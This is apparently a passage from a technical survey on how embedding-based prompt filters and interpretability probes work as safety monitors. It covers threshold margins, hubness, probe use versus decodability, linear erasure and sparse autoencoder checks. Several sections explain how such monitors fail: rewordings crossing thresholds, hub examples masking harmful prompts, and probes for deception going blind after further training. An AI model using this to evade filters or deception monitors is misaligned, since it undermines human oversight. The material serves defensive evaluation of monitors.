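A safe prompt's expected recall also depends on the number of prompts tested. For k = 5, it is 0.0005 in a test of 10,000 prompts and 0.16 in a batch of 32, the size Ganguly and colleagues used when they ran T3 during text generation. A detector fitted at one size would therefore need refitting at another. In the text generation experiment, they measured running time, which T3 increased by 1.5% to 6%.

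In a simulation in *Forte* (2024), the image method that T3 extends, all the unfamiliar test points come from the same shifted Gaussian. As with pooled inputs in anomaly detection, a shift is much easier to detect from many examples than from one.

### What the theorems assume

Ganguly and colleagues prove that some of their statistics differ on average between safe and harmful prompts when the two kinds of prompt have different distributions. In the first case, a share α of harmful prompts falls where safe prompts never occur, and the average precision for harmful prompts tends to 1 − α as the reference set grows, compared with 1 for safe prompts. The proof assumes that safe prompts occupy a bounded region and that their density never falls below a positive minimum there.

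In the second case, the two distributions may occupy the same region but must differ in density. Average coverage is then lower for harmful prompts, but the difference may be too small to help identify individual harmful prompts. Suppose the reference set and the test set are equally large and k = 1. Coverage is then 1 exactly when the new prompt's nearest neighbour in the two sets combined is a reference prompt. If the distributions are identical, this happens about 50% of the time. Now suppose that safe prompts are half as dense as harmful ones near half of the harmful prompts, and 1.5 times as dense near the rest. The nearest neighbour is then a reference prompt for 1/3 of the first half and 3/5 of the second, so average coverage falls to about 47%. A large sample would reveal this difference, but a single prompt would not, because its coverage is either 0 or 1.

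These results describe the limit of infinitely many examples, where the balls shrink to points. In high dimensions, the balls shrink very slowly. E5-large, one of T3's encoders, has an effective dimension of about 120 in the earlier table. If it spreads prompts evenly over that many dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, times as many examples.

The proofs do not depend on whether prompts are harmful. They apply equally to safe prompts about cooking and safe prompts about gardening, so a filter that satisfies every assumption may still block a new but harmless use.

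### Which sets one threshold can pick out

A different limit concerns filters that must enforce many policies. Suppose each policy has its own vector and should pick out a particular set of prompts, namely those whose dot product with that vector exceeds a threshold. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions this requires. They write the desired result as a matrix, with 1 where the policy should select the prompt and 0 elsewhere:

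| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drugs policy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraud policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can reproduce its entries exactly, which is 3 here. A filter only needs the selected prompts to score above the threshold and the others below it. The *thresholdable rank* is the smallest number of dimensions in which this is possible, which is 2 here. In one dimension, the prompts lie on a line, and no policy can select the middle one alone. In two dimensions, we can place the prompts 120° apart on a circle and give each policy the same vector as the prompt it selects. Each policy then has a cosine of 1 with that prompt and −0.5 with the others, so a threshold of 0.25 works for all three.

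The *margin* is the smallest distance between any of these cosines and the threshold, in this case 0.75. Two dimensions would still be enough for 1,000 policies that each select one of 1,000 prompts on the circle, but the margin would be only about 0.00001. A slight rewording could then move a prompt across the threshold.

Weller and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are query-item relevance matrices that no embedding can realize. They then estimated the practical limit by optimizing the vectors directly, without any text or encoder. For each number of dimensions, they added items until the optimizer could no longer find vectors that allowed each possible pair of items to be returned by some query. Extrapolating gave limits of about 4 million items for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

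Real encoders did much worse. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes quokkas?", each with two correct answers. Leading embedding models placed fewer than 20% of the correct descriptions among their top 100 results. Even with only 46 descriptions to search, no model reliably ranked both correct ones in its top 20.

Dimension cannot be the main cause of this second failure, because the optimizer had solved the 46-item problem with 12 dimensions and the encoders had 1,024 to 4,096. Training an encoder on similar examples barely helped. But Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it read them together with the 46 descriptions. A filter can likewise send its closest matches to a language model, which reads the prompt itself and not only its embedding.

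### The reply on margins

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite observation, that embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions work well on enormous collections. It cites an older result that if each query selects at most k items, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, however many items there are.

For k = 2, we can see why by using a polynomial. Each item gets a different number t and is represented by the coordinates t, t², t³ and t⁴. To select the items numbered a and b, a query can use the function −(t − a)²(t − b)², which is 0 at a and b and negative elsewhere. Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of the four coordinates plus a constant, so a threshold just below 0 selects exactly those two items. Using the same threshold for every query takes at most one more dimension.

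Five dimensions are therefore enough for every pair from any number of items, and the limit of 4 million at 1,024 dimensions reflects what the optimizer could find. Bangachev and colleagues found that a sigmoid loss, which scores each query–item pair separately, succeeded in far fewer dimensions than the loss Weller and colleagues used.

The polynomial solution is useless in practice because its margin can be tiny. For 1,000 items and k = 2, the proof guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If queries must be able to select every set of k items from a much larger collection of n, the best margin in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of this order.

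Weller and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound for a given margin m:

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/m).

For a million items, k = 100 and m = 0.05, the bound is 334 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues show that, at the best margin, the bound is too low by a factor that grows like log k.

Their proof that k log n dimensions are enough starts with vectors in a higher-dimensional space and projects them onto random directions. An older proof preserved the dot product of every query with every item, which required on the order of k² log n dimensions. The new proof only needs to roughly preserve the lengths of certain weighted averages of the item vectors. For a given query, the vectors of all items it should reject are first reversed. A query vector with margin m then exists exactly when every weighted average of the item vectors, including the reversed ones, has length at least m. If the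 projection roughly preserves these lengths, suitable query vectors must exist in the smaller space, although the proof does not construct them.

Modest dimensions can serve huge collections because log n grows slowly, rising by only 50% when a collection goes from a million items to a billion. The result shows that good vectors exist, but an encoder still has to produce them from text, and the encoders Weller and colleagues tested failed to do so.

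These limits apply when one embedding must support every possible set of k items, so they are less restrictive for most safety filters than they may seem. A filter with one fixed policy needs only one set, and a single hyperplane can select any subset of up to about d stored points in general position. The limits matter more for a filter that must follow any policy an operator writes. With k = 100, the best possible margin is about 0.05. A guarantee based on that margin would not cover even a close paraphrase, since two unit-length embeddings with a cosine of 0.95 are already 0.32 apart.

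### Hubs

A few stored examples can also cause a large share of a filter's errors. For a set of points, let N_k(x) be the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that in low dimensions, most points have a value near this average. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, can have much larger values. This effect is known as hubness. Other points, which *scikit-hubness* (2019) calls antihubs, are not among the k nearest neighbours of any point.

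Researchers usually measure hubness by the skewness of N_k, which is near 0 when the values are symmetric around the average. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports a skewness of −0.10, 2.32 and 11.62 for Gaussian data in three increasing dimensions. With the vectors scaled to length 1, the skewness was at most 0.37.

Differences in length explain most of this, because a shorter stored vector tends to be closer to every query. Among a million stored Gaussian vectors with d = 4,096, one whose squared length is four standard deviations below average is the nearest neighbour of roughly one query in 1,000, compared with an average of one in a million.

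Scaling to length 1 removes this cause, but a shared mean can also produce hubs, because a stored example close to the mean direction has a high cosine with almost everything. Suppose a typical stored attack has an average cosine of 0.72 with harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold of 0.86 is 3.5 standard deviations above that average, so the example causes false alarms on about 0.02% of harmless prompts. If another stored attack has an average cosine of 0.78, the same threshold is two standard deviations above its average, and it causes false alarms on 2.3%, about 100 times as many. Raising the threshold for all examples would reduce the hub's false alarms but make the other examples miss more reworded attacks.

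Hubness varies between encoders. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) measured it on descriptions of piano performances and found a skewness above 1 for several text embedding models, but much lower for BGE. A filter's developer should count how often each stored example is among the nearest neighbours of incoming queries, as *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) does, because an example can be a hub for ordinary traffic without being one among the stored attacks. The simplest correction is to give each stored example its own threshold, set on harmless prompts so that no example causes a disproportionate number of false alarms.

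Filters with safe examples have the opposite problem, since a hub among those examples can make a harmful prompt look familiar. In T3, an unusual safe prompt can have the same effect, because its nearest neighbours are far away, which makes the ball around it large. Any harmful prompt inside that ball gets a precision of 1, the same as an ordinary safe prompt.

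## What a probe shows about use and about absence

A monitor can classify inputs correctly without showing how the model produces its answers. If a probe detects deception accurately, the feature can be read from the activations. The claim that the model uses the feature is separate, and so is the claim that a model lacks a feature because no probe can find it.

For an operator who only needs alarms, it is enough that a probe can read the feature. Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by editing the feature also needs to know whether the model uses it. This may also affect how long a monitor keeps working. If the model doesn't use the copy that a probe reads, further training could change that copy without changing the behaviour, and the probe would fail without warning.

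### Levels of claims

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature:

| Level | What the claim means |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activation than without it |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to a stated error |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's representation vector, up to sign and scale |
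| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to |

A higher level does not always imply the lower ones. A probe's score on held-out data supports only levels 1 and 2. Absence means that level 1 is false for every possible decoder, and no single test, including a probe, establishes that.

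Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a different scale, with three rungs taken from the theory of causation, and illustrate it with refusals. The lowest rung is association, such as activations predicting whether a model will refuse a request. The second is intervention, such as replacing the activations and changing how often the model refuses. The third is counterfactual and concerns a particular case, such as whether a given change would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes".

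### Readable activations that have no effect

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes can read from activations with what the model uses, in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten objects. The model computes one activation for each patch of the image and one for the CLS token, which collects information for the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single activations. They also used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one image into a run on another. If the answer then changes to match the first image, the copied activations influence it.

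In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from one object's activation with over 90% accuracy, but copying that activation no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the one-object image already contained that object. Similarly, the count could be read from the CLS token from the middle layers on, but copying that token's activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

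Part of this follows from the architecture, since a standard vision transformer computes its answer from the CLS token alone and the object activations after the last layer cannot affect it. The low probe accuracy in the middle layers is harder to interpret. The probes had about 750 training images and the activations have 768 dimensions, so a probe could fit any training labels, and too little data may explain some of its errors. The copied activations may also lack an exact count. In one test with three objects, copying one object's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

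### Patching along one direction

To locate a single feature, researchers often copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can create an effect the feature does not have in the unmodified model.

Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is x. For the inputs 1 and 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second run into the first gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch makes this direction seem to carry the input, but it does so by opening a pathway that the network never uses in normal runs. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first value, which the network ignores,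 and adds part of it to the second, which is otherwise always 0.

Such directions are easy to find when many dimensions have no effect. In the language model GPT-2 Small, the MLP sublayer of each layer has 3,072 hidden values but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values cannot affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues used unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands something to someone, and the model has to supply the recipient's name, "Mary". They searched one of these sublayers for the direction along which patching most increased the model's preference for the wrong name.

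Patching along this direction reduced the preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7%. Without the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%. Copying all 3,072 values increased the preference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that later layers read, did much better in similar checks. Patching reduced the preference by 140.7% along the full direction, 127.5% without its disconnected part and 123.6% with the whole activation. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

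Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that removing the disconnected part also discredits the small network's obviously faithful direction, (0, 0, 1). The removal leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this direction changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

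This objection depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along vectors of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the output becomes 5 and the faithful direction passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the network has a single output and the connected parts of both directions are parallel. We therefore can't use this small network to determine whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the network's distinction between faithful and misleading directions artificial, since rotating the hidden values swaps their roles.

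Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share one signal, so a large shift in log-odds from one of them matters even if the prediction stays the same. Both groups find that the MLP sublayer normally contributes little to the task. Anyone who tests a probe vector by patching can therefore also patch the whole activation. If the single direction has an effect but the whole activation does not, the patch itself may have created that effect.

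### Which parts of a truth probe matter

Another way to test use is ablation, which removes part of an activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied it to a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction at layer 20 changed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements, so that direction influences behaviour.

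Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. A feature with strength f and dictionary vector v adds f(w·v) to the score of a probe with vector w. Ranking features by w·v alone finds those closest to the probe vector, regardless of how strongly they are active, so the researchers also ranked features by their contributions to the score. They made a third ranking using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each feature changes the model's answer.

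| 16 features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Ranked high by both w·v and gradient | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest to the probe vector | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features chosen with activation statistics changed nearly three times as many answers as removing those closest to the probe vector. But it also shifted the probe's score 2.4 times as much, so this comparison mostly shows that closeness to the probe vector (w·v) is a poor guide to which features affect the probe's score. The features that ranked high on both lists are better evidence of a gap between what the probe reads and what the model uses. Removing them hardly moved the probe's score, yet it changed twice as many answers as removing the features closest to the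 probe vector.

The changes did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A constant bias towards False would produce the same pattern, and setting a usually active feature to zero, instead of to its average, can cause such a bias. The experiment therefore does not show that the model lost information about individual statements. It also tested only one layer of one model.

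The features a probe uses can depend on how researchers fit it. Tiwari and colleagues tried logistic regression on the same task with different penalties on the weights, and training accuracy always stayed above 98%. Yet only about four of the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty were also among the 30 most important without a penalty.

### Other copies of the same information

Ablation is often used to test whether a model needs a feature, but the test works only if ablation removes the feature completely. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates. Suppose a model stores a binary value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model's performance after this ablation doesn't show whether it needs y. If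 later layers read the first coordinate, the model fails although y is still available, and if they read the second, the model is unaffected even if it needs y.

Jiang tested this on small networks with 128 dimensions, trained on three tasks: deciding whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), combining permutations, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to the remaining activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still read the nesting depth just as well.

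Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. On parity and permutations, removing one direction had reduced the model's accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. Testing only one direction had therefore made important representations look irrelevant.

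The larger test also has weaknesses. Most searches reached the limit of 100 directions, and for one type of network, a new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy. Deleting many directions also damages other features. On the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions eliminated 59% of the transformer's accuracy above chance. Random subspaces have the same dimension as the deleted one but not necessarily the same variance, so deleting them may remove much less information when activations are unevenly spread. In one run, parity became linearly unreadable after 23 deletions, but the model lost no accuracy. It may have used a nonlinear code or information stored elsewhere.

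The layer where a probe reads a feature most accurately can also differ from the layer where ablating the feature does the most damage. In the 12-layer model Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Removing up to 100 directions seems excessive for a yes-or-no feature such as parity. In the example with h = (y, y), removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 erases both copies at once. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, gives a general formula for linear erasure. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix and δ the difference between the mean activations with and without a binary feature. If Σ is invertible, the edited activation is

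x′ = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The numerator measures the feature with the probe vector Σ⁻¹δ, and the edit subtracts a multiple of δ, which serves as the representation vector. Averaging over each class shows that the edit makes the two class means equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any affine edit (a linear map plus a constant) that achieves linear erasure. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states the condition for perfect linear erasure as zero covariance between the feature and the edited activation, which for a binary feature is equivalent to equal class means.

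If two classes have the same mean representation, no linear probe beats a constant prediction under a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. A convex function's average is at least its value at the average, so a probe's average loss on each class is at least its loss at the class mean. Because both classes have the same mean, the probe does no better overall than a constant equal to its score at that mean.

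The guarantee does not cover every use of a linear score. For example, a one-coordinate activation might be 0 when the feature is absent and, when it is present, 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both class means are 0, so logistic regression finds nothing useful. But an alarm that fires above 0.5 catches 90% of positive cases with no false alarms, and the AUROC is 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes more generally that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal, because AUROC depends on ranking and not on expected convex loss.

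A nonlinear probe may still identify a feature perfectly after linear erasure. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability when the feature is present, and 0 when it is absent. Its absolute value then identifies the feature every time. Later layers of a model are also nonlinear, so linear erasure does not prevent the model from using the feature. Jiang cites a 2022 study by Ravfogel and colleagues in which an erasure that blocked one nonlinear probe did not block another.

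The guarantee also applies only to the distribution on which the means are equal. Suppose a feature raises the coordinate by 1 in conversations about finance and lowers it by 1 in conversations about medicine. If the two topics are equally common both among conversations with the feature and among those without it, the effects cancel and the overall means are equal. A probe trained only on finance conversations can still detect the feature.

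### When no probe finds a feature

A failed probe is even weaker evidence of absence than successful erasure. The probe may have been trained on too few examples, or on the wrong layer or token. The feature may also be stored in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can recover accurately, as with the two features that share one dimension in Shi and colleagues' example. Huang and Chang also found that activations can influence the answer even where a probe reads them poorly.

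At the input to a language model, every token has its own vector, so all the vectors together determine the text. They therefore contain information about every property of the text, although extracting it may take a great deal of computation. A claim that a property is absent is thus meaningful only for a stated layer, token position and type of decoder. For example, a developer can reasonably report that linear probes trained on 10,000 examples could not detect deception from the last token at layer 20, but this result does not show that the model has no representation of deception.

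### Features that need more than one direction

Some features need several directions, even when linear probes can read parts of them. Suppose a model places the twelve months at equal intervals around a circle. A probe pointing at January can detect January, which scores 1, while December and February both score 0.87. This direction alone can't tell December from February, so representing the month fully takes two dimensions.

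When a model represents the months as points on a circle, different training sets will produce different probes. A probe trained to distinguish January from July finds one axis of the circle, while one trained to distinguish April from October finds the perpendicular axis. The cosine similarity between the two probes is 0 even though both detect the month, so a low cosine similarity does not show that two probes detect unrelated features. Deleting the first axis would also leave April and October as easy to distinguish as before.

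Joshi and colleagues list the step from a subspace to a single direction among the common gaps in interpretability research. They cite 2025 papers by Engels and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues to support the view that a probe may find only the most predictive direction of a larger representation. Truth may be such a representation. Bürger and colleagues, whose work is the source of Tiwari and colleagues' probe, describe a truth subspace that takes account of whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

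### Sparse autoencoders with nearly random directions

In Shi and colleagues' terms, a sparse autoencoder achieves identification if its dictionary vectors match the model's representation vectors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores are evidence of identification. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions whose dictionary vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

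| Score | Trained | Nearly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (how well a description predicts when a feature is active) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (accuracy of classification from a single feature) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (changing one fact without changing others) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, these autoencoders could learn a good deal more than "nearly random" suggests. The model has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any chosen direction.

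Korznikov and colleagues also tested versions with tighter limits on training. When they fixed the dictionary vectors completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When they fixed the encoder's directions instead, explained variance was 0.60 and the causal editing score was 0.63, but only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). Training clearly improves these three scores, but high scores are still poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

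Sparse probing is the least informative of the four. Accuracy was 0.65 with the encoder's directions fixed at random and 0.70 with the trained version at the same sparsity. The test uses labels to pick the best of 73,728 features, and among that many random directions, some will match any given concept fairly well. Suppose the activations vary equally in 50 dimensions and the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.99. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.55 with that probe, which by the earlier formula gives an AUROC of about 0.90.

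An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well when its dictionary is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. This matters for safety because deception or sabotage may be rare in the training text.

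The artificial task was demanding, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations suggest that accurate nonlinear recovery would take about 200 dimensions. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common, so the task was not impossible. In that version, the other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are currently evaluated, not of the autoencoders themselves. They propose that new autoencoders clearly outperform the random versions before researchers treat a high score as evidence of real features. A monitor that uses one autoencoder feature as its alarm does not depend on these scores, because developers can measure its error rate directly on labelled test data.
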